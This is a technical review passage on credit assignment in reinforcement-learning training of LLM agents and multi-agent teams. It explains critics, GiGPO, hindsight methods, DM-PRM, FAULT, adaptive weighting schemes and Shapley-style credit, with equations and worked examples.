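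The environment must also let the agent return to an earlier point. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that an agent cannot repeatedly restart from the moment before it sent an email or deleted a file. Simulators avoid this problem, but live systems usually do not.

A critic, a model that predicts the final reward from the current position, can replace most of the continuations. Temporal-difference training adjusts each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual outcome. The critic can therefore learn from single rollouts, because what it learns about a position in one rollout also improves its predictions for similar positions in others. The basic quantity is the change between successive predictions $\hat V$:

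$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward received at that step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Generalized advantage estimation combines this change with later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much later events affect an action's score. Suppose the agent opens the empty cabinet, then opens the drawer and goes on to succeed. The critic predicts 0.56 before the agent opens the cabinet, 0.40 after that, and 1 after it opens the drawer. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, opening the cabinet scores −0.16. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it scores +0.14, because half of the later 0.60 rise in the prediction is added to its score. With $\lambda = 1$, it scores +0.44, the outcome minus the first prediction. Lowering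 $\lambda$ reduces the noise from the final outcome but makes the score depend more on the critic's accuracy.

*AgentPRM* uses these estimates to train a scorer for agents, which learns to predict how promising the position is after each action and how much that changes from one action to the next. (*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* also calls its method AgentPRM, but computes its training targets from the average outcomes of rollouts.) A critic needs many fewer environment steps than repeated continuations, but the developer has to train another model, and that model's errors directly affect the scores.

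GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), needs no critic. It scores an action by comparing it with actions taken in the same situation in other rollouts of the same task. Suppose three rollouts all reach the same closed fridge. One succeeds 5 steps later, one succeeds 15 steps later and one fails. With a success reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, their discounted returns are $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$ and 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.41, gives the actions taken at the fridge scores of +0.36, +0.05 and −0.41. GiGPO adds this comparison to the usual comparison of whole rollouts.

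Computing the scores takes almost no extra work, since they reuse rollouts that GRPO would generate anyway. But each return also reflects everything the agent did after leaving the fridge, so a good action can score badly because of a later mistake. Zhu and colleagues note that a failed rollout is penalised at every situation it shares with a successful one, wherever the error was. A situation that only one rollout reaches gets no step score. GraphGPO, which Fan and colleagues use as a baseline, links the situations from all rollouts of a task into a graph and scores steps by their distance from success.

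### Using the answer or the ending

A critic can score actions better if it has information the agent lacks. In *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an agent works with a simulated person on a program or a web page over several turns. During training, the critic receives information that the agent never sees, such as the reference solution. It can then identify a question that drew out a crucial requirement, even if the agent lacked the information to predict this when asking.

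The critic learns from pairs of rollouts for the same task. It gives every turn a score, and training raises the total for the better rollout above the total for the worse one. The agent then learns to prefer the turns that the critic scores highly. The method requires a trained critic and a reference solution or similar material for each training task. The critic may also reward a lucky guess that matches the solution.

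Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the ending of the rollout itself. Their method, HCAPO, builds on a theory in which an action deserves more credit if knowing the outcome makes it more probable. It weights the discounted outcome $\gamma^{T-t}R$ by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the action when the agent chose it, and $h$ is its probability once the final situation is known. To estimate $h$, HCAPO adds the successful ending to the model's prompt and computes the average probability the model now gives to the tokens of the original action. The model only reads existing text and writes nothing new, so this takes about 8.3% of total training time.

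HCAPO divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the same rollout, instead of by $\pi$, which Tan and colleagues consider impractical to compute for actions written in free text. This can change how the actions rank. Suppose the average is 0.6. An obvious action with a probability of 0.9 both before and after the ending is known should have a ratio of 1, but it gets 1.5. An action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 should have a ratio of 2.5, but it gets 0.83. The score therefore partly measures how predictable an action is, rather than how much it contributed.

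HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the outcome, so if failure earns zero, every action in a failed rollout has a hindsight value of zero. HCAPO can therefore identify useful actions in successful rollouts but not mistakes in failed ones. In successful rollouts, it discards negative hindsight scores to avoid penalizing actions that may have been necessary.

### Reading scores from a model that has already been trained

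Oh and colleagues obtain scores without training a scorer or running more rollouts. They compare how probable an action is under a model trained by reinforcement learning and under its reference model, usually the version from before that training. Many training methods reward success but subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective has the form

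$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives the advantage directly:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

An action's score is $+1.10\beta$ if training raised its probability from 10% to 30%, and $-1.61\beta$ if training lowered it from 10% to 2%. Oh and colleagues call this score the progress advantage and prove that the formula holds even when the environment responds randomly, as users and external tools do.

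The formula is exact only if the trained model is optimal for its training objective and the reference is the true one. Developers rarely publish every intermediate version of a model, so most of the experiments used a publicly available base model as a substitute for the true reference. In a controlled test on the puzzle game Sokoban, Oh and colleagues trained a model themselves and used the scores to choose one of 128 rollouts for each puzzle. They chose a successful rollout every time when they used the true reference, but did only 4.1 points better than random choice when they used the substitute. Averaging the weights of the substitute and the trained model closed about 60% of the gap.

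The scores are for single tokens, so a user also has to decide how to combine them into a score for an action, and the best way to do this varied between applications. More fundamentally, the advantage reflects whatever the earlier training rewarded, so if that included a polite tone as well as finished tasks, the scores will reflect both. Oh and colleagues tested the method for choosing among finished rollouts, predicting failure and locating errors, but not as a reward for further training.

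### Asking one question about each step

DM-PRM, the method of Fan and colleagues, uses a general-purpose decision model called Jev 1.13, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities, not with grades like those of MAPPA's coach. DM-PRM works as follows:

1. The agent finishes a rollout, and the software writes a log of every action and the environment's response. The last line states whether the task succeeded.
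2. The decision model receives the task, the first observation and the log, with one question for each step: did this step make progress toward completing the task? One request can hold 24 questions, so a 50-step rollout takes three.
3. The model returns a probability of "yes" for each step.
4. The software compares each probability with those of other steps from rollouts of the same task and adds the result to the advantage used in training.

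The probability in step 3 is the decision model's confidence that the step fits the description of progress in the question, not the agent's chance of completing the task. The question's wording therefore determines what the score measures.

The same scorer measures different things in ALFWorld and WebShop because the question is worded differently for each. In ALFWorld, opening an unsearched place that could hold a needed object counts as progress. Opening the empty cabinet therefore counts, and the score mostly reflects whether the action was sensible. In WebShop, the model is told to judge actions in hindsight, using the outcome. If the purchase was right, opening that product and choosing those options were right too, and a search counts only if the agent then opened a product from the results.

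Before any training, Fan and colleagues tried the ALFWorld question on 5,814 steps from rollouts that mixed expert and random actions. These are some of the average scores:

| Step | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Taking an object the task names | 0.92 |
| Going to a place for the first time | 0.44 |
| Returning to a place | 0.17 |
| Looking around, examining or checking the inventory | 0.10 |
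| Taking some other object | 0.07 |

The scores broadly match the instructions in the question. They also reflect more than the rollout's outcome, which the model reads in the log. In the first 25 iterations of one training run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the scores, and the rollout's outcome explained 7%.

Scoring 1,000 steps cost about 4 cents, and calls to the decision model cost less than $20 for a full ALFWorld training run. Scoring took under 2% of training time. On four sets of error-finding problems, using a large language model as the judge cost tens to hundreds of times more.

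The method requires no step labels, but it needs some preparation for each environment. Fan and colleagues chose the final WebShop question from four versions, using scripted rollouts in which they knew which steps were right. They also added notes to the log when a click had no effect, because the website gives no message. The decision model is a commercial service whose training data are unknown, so others cannot check whether they include material from these two well-known benchmarks.

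### Diagnosing errors and putting a price on them

In FAULT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, the agent finds the errors in its own rollouts. A separate regression on task outcomes determines how much each type of error matters.

A small model cannot reliably diagnose rollouts without first being trained to do so. For a 4-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, diagnose 2,880 rollouts and sort the errors into a fixed list of 25 types in eight families. They then trained the agent to reproduce most of these diagnoses and did not use the stronger model again.

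During reinforcement learning, the agent is told whether each finished rollout succeeded and writes three diagnoses of it, each listing at most five errors. Each error must include its type, the step number and an exact quotation from that step. Software discards an error if its type is not on the list, the step does not exist or the quotation does not match. Of the 14,484 errors that GPT-5.6 Sol reported at the start, 95.4% passed these checks, and the rest failed because their quotations did not match.

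The check prevents the agent from inventing events, but it does not test whether a real event was a mistake. For example, an agent could quote "open cabinet 1" accurately and wrongly call it an error.

The next step is to estimate the price of each type of error. For every rollout $i$ of a task, FAULT calculates $x_i$, a list of how often each type occurs per step. It then looks for coefficients $\beta$ that explain which rollouts of the task succeeded. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of successful rollouts, the model gives it the probability

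$$\Pr(\mathcal{Y}) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{Y}} \beta^\top x_i\right)}{\sum_{\Gamma:\,|\Gamma|=|\mathcal{Y}|}\exp\left(\sum_{i\in\Gamma}\beta^\top x_i\right)}$$

The denominator covers every set of rollouts that could have succeeded, given the number that did. With three successes among eight rollouts, there are 56 such sets. Because the formula compares only rollouts of the same task, a type of error does not get a large penalty just because it is common on hard tasks.

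Suppose one of two rollouts succeeded and the other failed, and the only type of error occurs in 5% of the steps of one and 20% of the steps of the other. If the error's coefficient $\beta$ is 0, the two are equally likely to be the success. If $\beta = -8$, the rollout with fewer errors has a 77% chance of being the success. The regression finds the coefficients that make the observed successes most probable, with corrections to keep the estimates stable when data are scarce. Error types with negative coefficients get penalties in proportion to the coefficients' size, and the largest penalty is 1. Other types get no penalty. From update 30 onwards, FAULT re-estimates the penalties every ten updates, using recent rollouts.

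FAULT then sets a total penalty for the rollout and divides it among the steps with verified errors. If an error at step 4 has a weight of 1 and an error at step 9 has a weight of 0.25, step 4 takes 86% of the penalty and step 9 takes 14%, after the earliest error is given extra weight. The total cannot exceed 90% of the difference between the rewards for success and failure, so a successful rollout with errors does not score below a failed one when whole rollouts are compared.

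The regression weights measure association, not cause, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that is already lost may keep revisiting the same places, which would make revisiting look harmful even if the decisive mistake came earlier. The diagnoser is also given the outcome, so it may search harder for errors in failed rollouts and create part of the association. GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average of 5.1 verified errors in failed rollouts and 3.4 in successful ones, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is real.

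The agent and the diagnoser are the same model, so training could teach it to report fewer errors. FAULT removes the direct incentive by excluding the diagnosis text from the reinforcement-learning update. The main computational overhead is generating three full diagnoses for each rollout.

### Which scores remain when every rollout fails?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRCA* that 85.6% of the early training groups of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had no successes. Human annotators and a language-model judge still found a useful signal, such as a valid operation or visible progress, in 72.2% of the actions in the failed rollouts.

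Whether a method can use such actions depends on where its scores come from.

| Source of the scores | Signal from a group in which every rollout fails and earns zero |
|---|---|
| Repeated continuations | Only if some of the continuations succeed |
| AgentPRM's critic | Yes, if the critic has learned from successes elsewhere |
| GiGPO | None, because every return is zero |
| SWEET-RL's critic | Yes, once it has learned from better and worse rollouts |
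| HCAPO | None, because it multiplies by the outcome |
| Progress advantage | Yes, from the model's earlier training |
| DM-PRM | Yes, from the decision model's judgment |
| FAULT | Yes, if the verified errors lead to different penalties |

FAULT still depends on successes in other groups, because a group in which every rollout fails cannot help set the penalties for errors. Its initial penalties for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld came from 99 groups that contained both successes and failures. FAULT would have no basis for setting penalties on a family of tasks that the agent had never completed.

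TRCA avoids this requirement with checklists that a language model writes for each type of task before training begins. The items describe useful information the agent might discover, required operations it might complete, and invalid actions. Software checks every step against the list using the environment's responses, with no further calls to a judge. One part of the score rewards an item each time a step satisfies it, and another rewards it only the first time, so repeating a useful action earns less than full credit. The method can score a rollout without any previous success, but only for kinds of progress that the checklist anticipates.

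Fan and colleagues examined DM-PRM's scores in the nine groups of ALFWorld rollouts from the first training iteration that contained no success. Steps that went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of the 3,600 steps, but 93% of the highest-scoring tenth. In one rollout, the agent received high scores for reaching and opening the fridge and the microwave and for taking a potato, while attempts that did nothing scored near zero. The scorer can thus distinguish steps that do something from steps that do nothing, even in groups without a success. The figures do not establish that the high-scoring actions would have led to a success, because an agent can also open the wrong cabinet or carry away the wrong object.

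## How does a score become a change in the model?

The training algorithm has to turn a per-action score into an advantage before using it to update the model. It may add the scores of later actions, subtract an average and combine the result with the outcome reward. Each of these choices can change whether the same score makes an action more or less likely.

### Adding up later scores

MAPPA puts the coach's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and credits each action with its own score plus the scores of the agent's later actions:

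$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of action $k$, minus a small penalty if the model drifts from its starting version. The sum gives an action credit for the later actions it made possible. For example, a data engineer agent that inspects the tables carefully may write better cleaning code in its next action, and the higher score for that code also counts toward the inspection.

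DM-PRM credits each action with only its own score. This rule and MAPPA's are both special cases of the discounted sum $\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t} r_k$, with $\gamma = 0$ for DM-PRM and $\gamma = 1$ for MAPPA.

Suppose an agent takes three mediocre actions in one rollout, each scored 0.5. In another rollout, it completes the task with a single good action, scored 0.9. The table shows each action's advantage if these four actions make up the whole batch and the algorithm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

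| Action | Own score | Own and later scores added | Advantage from the sums | Advantage from own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mediocre action | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.47 | −0.58 |
| Second mediocre action | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.07 | −0.58 |
| Third mediocre action | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −0.58 |
| Single good action | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.21 | +1.73 |

With the sums, the first mediocre action gets the largest advantage and the good action gets a negative one. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment.

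Some of the distortion averages out. If two more turns always follow the first, every possible first action gets a similar bonus, which makes the updates noisier but favors none of the options. The bonus matters when the agent's choice determines how many turns follow. Three mediocre turns scored 0.5 each earn 1.5 in total, while one good turn earns 0.9, so an agent that maximizes the total has an incentive to spread its work over more turns. MAPPA's turn limits restrict this, but a modeler with five turns would still earn more from five actions scored 0.3 than from one perfect action. A discount weakens the incentive. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the three mediocre actions get 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5, all less than the good action's 0.9.

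Crediting an action only with its own score has the opposite weakness, because the action earns nothing for what it makes possible later unless the scorer accounts for those effects. DM-PRM's decision model can partly do this because its input includes the log of the whole rollout. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their step credit adds an objective, which can change what the agent learns, unlike forms of reward shaping that preserve the best policy.

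If the scores measure progress, the algorithm has to add later scores to an action's own score, as the earlier example of a safe and a hard route showed. But if a coach has already raised an action's score because the action will help later, adding the later scores counts that help twice.

### Which actions should an action be compared with?

DM-PRM uses this formula to compare the steps of a task:

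$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu_x}{\max(\sigma_x,\ 0.1)}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the decision model's probability for step $k$ of rollout $i$, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in all rollouts of task $x$. The lower limit of 0.1 prevents tiny differences between scores from turning into large credits. The software then adds $w\,c_{i,k}$ to the advantage from the outcome, where $w$ is a fixed weight.

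This worked in ALFWorld but not in WebShop. The table shows some average scores from the first training iteration, before any update.

| ALFWorld (all steps: 0.15) | Score | WebShop (all steps: 0.20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open something | 0.40 | Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Take an object | 0.37 | Search | 0.46 |
| Put an object somewhere | 0.37 | Open a product | 0.25 |
| Go somewhere | 0.26 | Select an option | 0.18 |
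| Look or examine | 0.09 | Buy | 0.08 |

In ALFWorld, the kinds of action that complete a task score above the average, so training reinforces them. In WebShop, the agent can succeed only by buying something, but an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases score low while searches score high. When credit is based on comparing purchases with searches, the agent learns to browse more and buy less. In a pilot run, episodes ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations.

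The decision model was right to give those purchases low scores. The mistake was to treat a low score for bad purchases as evidence against buying in general. Fan and colleagues corrected this by comparing each step only with steps of its own kind:

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu_{x,\kappa(i,k)}}{\max(\sigma_x,\ 0.1)}$$

where $\kappa(i,k)$ is the kind of the step and $\mu_{x,\kappa}$ is the average score of that kind among the rollouts of task $x$. With this formula, purchases did not fall in the pilot.

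Suppose a task has the WebShop averages in the table and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first formula gives an average purchase a credit of −0.6 and an average search +1.3, while the second gives both 0. A purchase of the right product with a score of 0.9 gets a large credit under both formulas, +3.5 under the first and +4.1 under the second, but an untrained agent rarely makes one.

A step's kind is its page type and action type together, such as buying on a product page. If the software compared clicks that do nothing only with each other, their average credit would be zero, the same as for useful actions. It therefore counts such a click on a product page as an attempt to select an option, so that the click ranks below real selections.

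With the second formula, only the outcome reward can teach the agent to choose between kinds of action. The credit can teach it which product to buy, but not whether to buy or keep searching. The outcome reward can't teach this either when every rollout in a group fails, which happens in most WebShop groups at the start of training. If only one rollout in a group makes a purchase, that purchase's score equals the average, so it gets no credit.

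Zhang argues that the choice of reference action is part of the definition of credit. A purchase can compare well with the agent's other purchases but badly with another search, or the reverse. Fan and colleagues recommend checking the average score for each kind of action before the first update. If the kinds of action that complete the task score below the overall average, training with the simple comparison will make the model less likely to choose them.

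### Should agents share a baseline?

Li and colleagues argue that GRPO's comparison also breaks down in a team of agents that do different jobs. GRPO assumes that all attempts in a group start from the same input, but only the first agent receives the same input every time. If a problem solver writes different reasoning in two rollouts, the agent that checks it with code receives two different inputs, so comparing its two actions is not a fair test. A developer could fix the first agent's output and sample the second agent repeatedly, but every agent would then need its own set of rollouts, and the agents could not adapt to each other.

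MAPPA therefore pools all agents and all tasks in the training batch:

$$\hat A_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the batch. Li and colleagues add that a large pool reduces the effect of noise in the coach's scores.

This argument shows a weakness in GRPO's comparison, but it does not show that comparing against the whole batch is better. Two data engineers working on the same tables have more in common than a data engineer and an analyst working on different tables. Different inputs do not bias the update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. They make the baseline less accurate and the update noisier, but so can pooling unlike agents.

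Adding each action's score to those of the same agent's later actions makes the agents even harder to compare. Suppose the coach gives every action in the data-science team the same score, 0.5, and the data engineer, modeler and analyst use all of their 3, 5 and 2 turns. The sums then have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The modeler's actions get an average advantage of +0.47, the data engineer's −0.31 and the analyst's −0.70.

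*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should not share a baseline. It studies teams trained with GRPO on only an outcome reward, so all the agents share the group's mean and standard deviation. Some agents act more often than others, and in different situations, so the typical reward can differ between agents even though the whole team shares each outcome.

Suppose a team answers the same question five times and succeeds four times. It calls its search agent once in one successful rollout and three times in the failed one. The group's mean outcome is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's action in the successful rollout gets an advantage of +0.5, and each of its three actions in the failed rollout gets −2. But the average outcome over the search agent's four actions is 0.25, so the shared baseline of 0.8 is far too high for that agent.

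Feng and colleagues calculate how much this enlarges the updates. If $g_k$ is the contribution of one action by agent $k$ to the gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z_k\|^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \Delta_k$$

$z_k$ is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely, before the advantage scales it. $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the agent's own actions, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the same quantities for the whole group. The correction $\Delta_k$ accounts for any relationship between the reward and the size of $z_k$. Feng and colleagues report that this correction is often small. In the example, the fraction is about 3.1, so the average squared size of the search agent's gradient is roughly three times what it would be if the fraction were 1.

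Dr. MAS makes the fraction exactly 1 by using $(R - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$ as the advantage, where $R$ is the outcome reward. The search agent's actions in the example then get an advantage of +1.73 in the success and −0.58 in each failure.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a two-agent team for mathematics and a three-agent team that answers questions by searching. In a search team whose agents had separate 3-billion-parameter models, GRPO produced frequent spikes in gradient size, and the search agent had the largest. Normalizing separately for each agent made the gradients smaller and much smoother. Average accuracy over 16 attempts per question rose by about 3.2 percentage points in mathematics (a relative gain of 5.6%) and 5.3 points in search (15.2%).

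About three quarters of the search gain comes from one of the four configurations. In that configuration, which used separate 7-billion-parameter models, the team of agents trained with GRPO stopped calling its search agent and reached only 28.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the large gradients. In the other three configurations, separate normalization added between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The strongest evidence for separate normalization is therefore that it prevents an occasional collapse, and its usual benefit is smaller.

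In the configuration that collapsed, they also changed the mean and the standard deviation one at a time:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 28.0% |
| Per agent | Shared | 39.1% |
| Shared | Per agent | 42.9% |
| Per agent | Per agent | 43.8% |

Either change prevented most of the damage. The standard deviation mattered more, which suggests that the agents' rewards differed more in their spread than in their average.

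"Global" means different things in Dr. MAS and MAPPA, so Dr. MAS does not directly refute MAPPA. In Dr. MAS, Feng and colleagues criticize shared statistics within a single task, with one outcome reward for the team. MAPPA shares statistics across the whole batch and uses a separate coach score for each action. The formula for gradient size still applies if sums of coach scores replace the outcome. Coach scores can even create a mismatch where outcomes would not. If every agent acts exactly once per rollout, all agents have the same average outcome and Dr. MAS changes nothing, but a coach may still score one role higher than another.

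Normalizing separately for each agent would remove the differences between agents in the data-science example, but not those between turns. The modeler's first action would still count for more than its last, even though both scored 0.5.

### How much should the step scores count?

The training algorithm also has to weight the step scores relative to the outcome. MAPPA has no separate outcome term. The coach receives the ground truth only when scoring the last agent's last action, and it determines how much the ground truth affects that score.

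DM-PRM gives the step credit a fixed weight in each environment. With a weight of 1 in WebShop, the step credit dominated the update and the agent learned to buy late, so Fan and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.3. They kept a weight of 1 in ALFWorld, though a lower weight might have been better in the long run. In single runs there, the agent trained with a weight of 0.3 succeeded less often than the one trained with a weight of 1 after 10 iterations (22.7% against 35.9%), but more often after 60 iterations (77.1% against 72.1% in rooms of the kind they had trained in).

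GiGPO also uses a fixed weight to add its step comparison, $A_S$, to the credit for the whole rollout, $A_E$. But later actions distort the step comparison more in some situations than in others. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which the agent has to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in a particular flavor. Two rollouts reach the same product page and correctly select the flavor, but one finishes in 8 steps, while the other visits more pages and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of +3.33 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one.

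AdaStep gives the step comparison its own weight in each situation $s$:

$$A(s,a) = A_E + w(s)\,A_S(s,a)$$

$$w(s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

The numerator measures how much the expected return $Q$ differs between actions. The second term in the denominator measures how much the return $R$ still varies when the agent takes the same action. The weight is therefore the share of the variation that the choice of action explains. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight minimizes the average squared error between the step comparison and the true advantage. The proof assumes that the returns are independent samples. This assumption fails if an agent passes through the same situation several times in one rollout, because those returns all depend on the same ending.

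Suppose an agent opens a drawer four times in the same situation and succeeds three times, and opens the fridge four times and succeeds once. If we ignore discounting, the total variance of the outcomes is 0.25, and the difference between the two actions accounts for 0.0625 of it, so the weight is 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25. The weight would be 1 if the drawer always led to success and the fridge never did, and 0 if both actions did so equally often.

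For the meat snacks, AdaStep changes the two advantages to +1.07 and +0.35. The weight can shrink a misleading step comparison until the credit for the whole rollout outweighs it, but it can't reverse the comparison because it is never negative. This does not help when the rollout's credit is misleading too. In an ALFWorld task that required a cooled pot, one agent cleaned the pot, which did nothing to cool it, and later succeeded. AdaStep reduced the advantage of the cleaning from +4.13 to +0.86, which is still positive, so training still encourages the useless action.

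Wang and colleagues compared AdaStep with GiGPO using three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text environment for elementary science tasks. Averaged over three runs, AdaStep's success rate was higher in every case, by 0.5 to 9.4 points. Computing the credit took about 1% longer with AdaStep. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AdaStep also did better than every fixed weight they tried on WebShop and ALFWorld.

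AdaStep can estimate its weight only if the agent tried at least two different actions in a situation and took each at least twice. Otherwise, it sets the weight to 1 and uses the full step comparison. This default is surprising for a method that shrinks unreliable estimates, but it worked best in the experiments. On WebShop, the 7-billion-parameter agent reached 82.4% with this default, 80.1% with a default of 0 and 77.0% with the average of the estimated weights. GiGPO reached 77.6%. The formula doesn't determine the default, yet the choice changed the result by up to 5.4 percentage points, compared with AdaStep's 4.8-point advantage over GiGPO.

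*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different weight, based on how surprising the agent's own output was. The method, GACA, calculates the average negative log-probability of the tokens in each output and divides it by the average for the rollout. If the result is $c_t$, the advantage is

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A_E + \lambda_t\,A_S, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

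GACA gives the step comparison a weight of 0.75 when the output is of average surprise, and a weight of 1 when it is twice as surprising. Unlike in AdaStep, the credit for the whole rollout gets the remaining weight. Suppose that credit is +1 and the step comparison is −0.6. The advantage is then +0.04 for an output 40% as surprising as average, −0.20 for one of average surprise, and −0.60 for one twice as surprising as average.

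The reasoning is that a surprising output suggests the agent was undecided between several actions. If those actions lead to different results, a comparison at that step can detect a difference that the rollout's outcome may not show. This assumes that the agent was uncertain about what to do, not how to phrase it, and that the actions differ in value. The supporting theorem makes both assumptions and also holds the noise in the two signals fixed.

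The experiments support the link between surprise and indecision. In 32 pairs of situations from ALFWorld rollouts, two new outputs contained different actions 17.9% of the time in the more surprising situation and 10.4% in the less surprising one. This test did not measure whether the different actions led to different results.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld gave these success rates:

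| How the two signals were mixed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rollout credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Equal weights, the best fixed mixture tried | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each rollout | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Either signal alone did worse than any mixture. Shuffling the same weights onto the wrong steps lowered performance by more than 8 points, so the gain depends on which steps get the larger weights. However, each figure is an average over three evaluations of a selected checkpoint, not over three training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gaps.

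The two methods can give opposite weights to the same step. If an agent is uncertain which of two equally good cabinets to open, its output may be surprising, and GACA will then give the step comparison a high weight. Given enough attempts from the same situation, AdaStep will give it little weight because the choice makes no difference to the return. AdaStep's weight is the right one here, since any difference between the returns comes from what happened later. But AdaStep needs those repeated attempts, whereas GACA can compute its weight from a single rollout.

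## Can a scorer find the action or the agent at fault?

When we blame an action for a failure, we claim that a better action would have changed the result. In the missing-file example, we could test this by restarting the team just before the data engineer's last action. We would have the engineer save `X_test.pkl`, let the modeler and the analyst continue as usual, and see whether they produce a submission. To test a whole agent, we would replace everything it contributed.

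Even this test can identify more than one culprit. The team would also have succeeded if the analyst had noticed the gap and rebuilt the file from the original table. Repeated comparisons show how much each change matters, but someone still has to choose a rule for dividing the credit.

### Rules from earlier work on teams

Research on multi-agent learning produced several such rules long before language models. Wolpert and Tumer (2001) worked with difference rewards, which compare the team's result with the result if one agent had done something else:

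$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's result, $a$ is the list of everyone's actions, $a_{-i}$ is the same list without agent $i$'s action, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so the agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's result. The method needs a second run or a simulator, and the credit depends on the chosen default.

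COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the default with the agent's own typical behavior. A critic predicts the result for each action the agent could have taken while its teammates' actions stay the same. The baseline is the average of these predictions, weighted by how often the agent would choose each action:

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i)\big)$$

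where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen. Suppose an agent searches 75% of the time and answers immediately 25% of the time, and the critic predicts success rates of 90% and 50%. The baseline is 80%, so searching gets +0.1 and answering gets −0.3. A language model's action is a whole message, and nobody can sum over all possible messages. A developer can only sample a few.

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ for the result of a smaller team $S$, it is

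$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a searcher alone succeeds on 20% of tasks, a solver alone on 40%, both together on 90%, and an empty team on none.

| | Searcher | Solver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if the searcher joins first | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Contribution if the solver joins first | 50 | 40 | 90 |
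| Shapley value (average) | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Difference reward (agent removed) | 50 | 70 | 120 |

The difference rewards add up to more than the team achieved, because each agent gets full credit for the benefit of working together. They can also add up to less. If two agents could each solve every task alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

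Zhang's credit-assignment survey lists the Shapley value's attractive properties. The credits add up to the total result, equal contributors get equal credit, and an agent that never changes the result gets none. But an exact calculation requires the result of every subteam, and there are $2^n$ of them: 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20. Measuring each subteam's success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points can take 100 runs, so a team of ten could need about 100,000 runs for a single task. Treating every action in a 20-action rollout as a separate player would take even more runs. SCAR, which treats segments of a language model's output as the players, therefore approximates the Shapley value by sampling.

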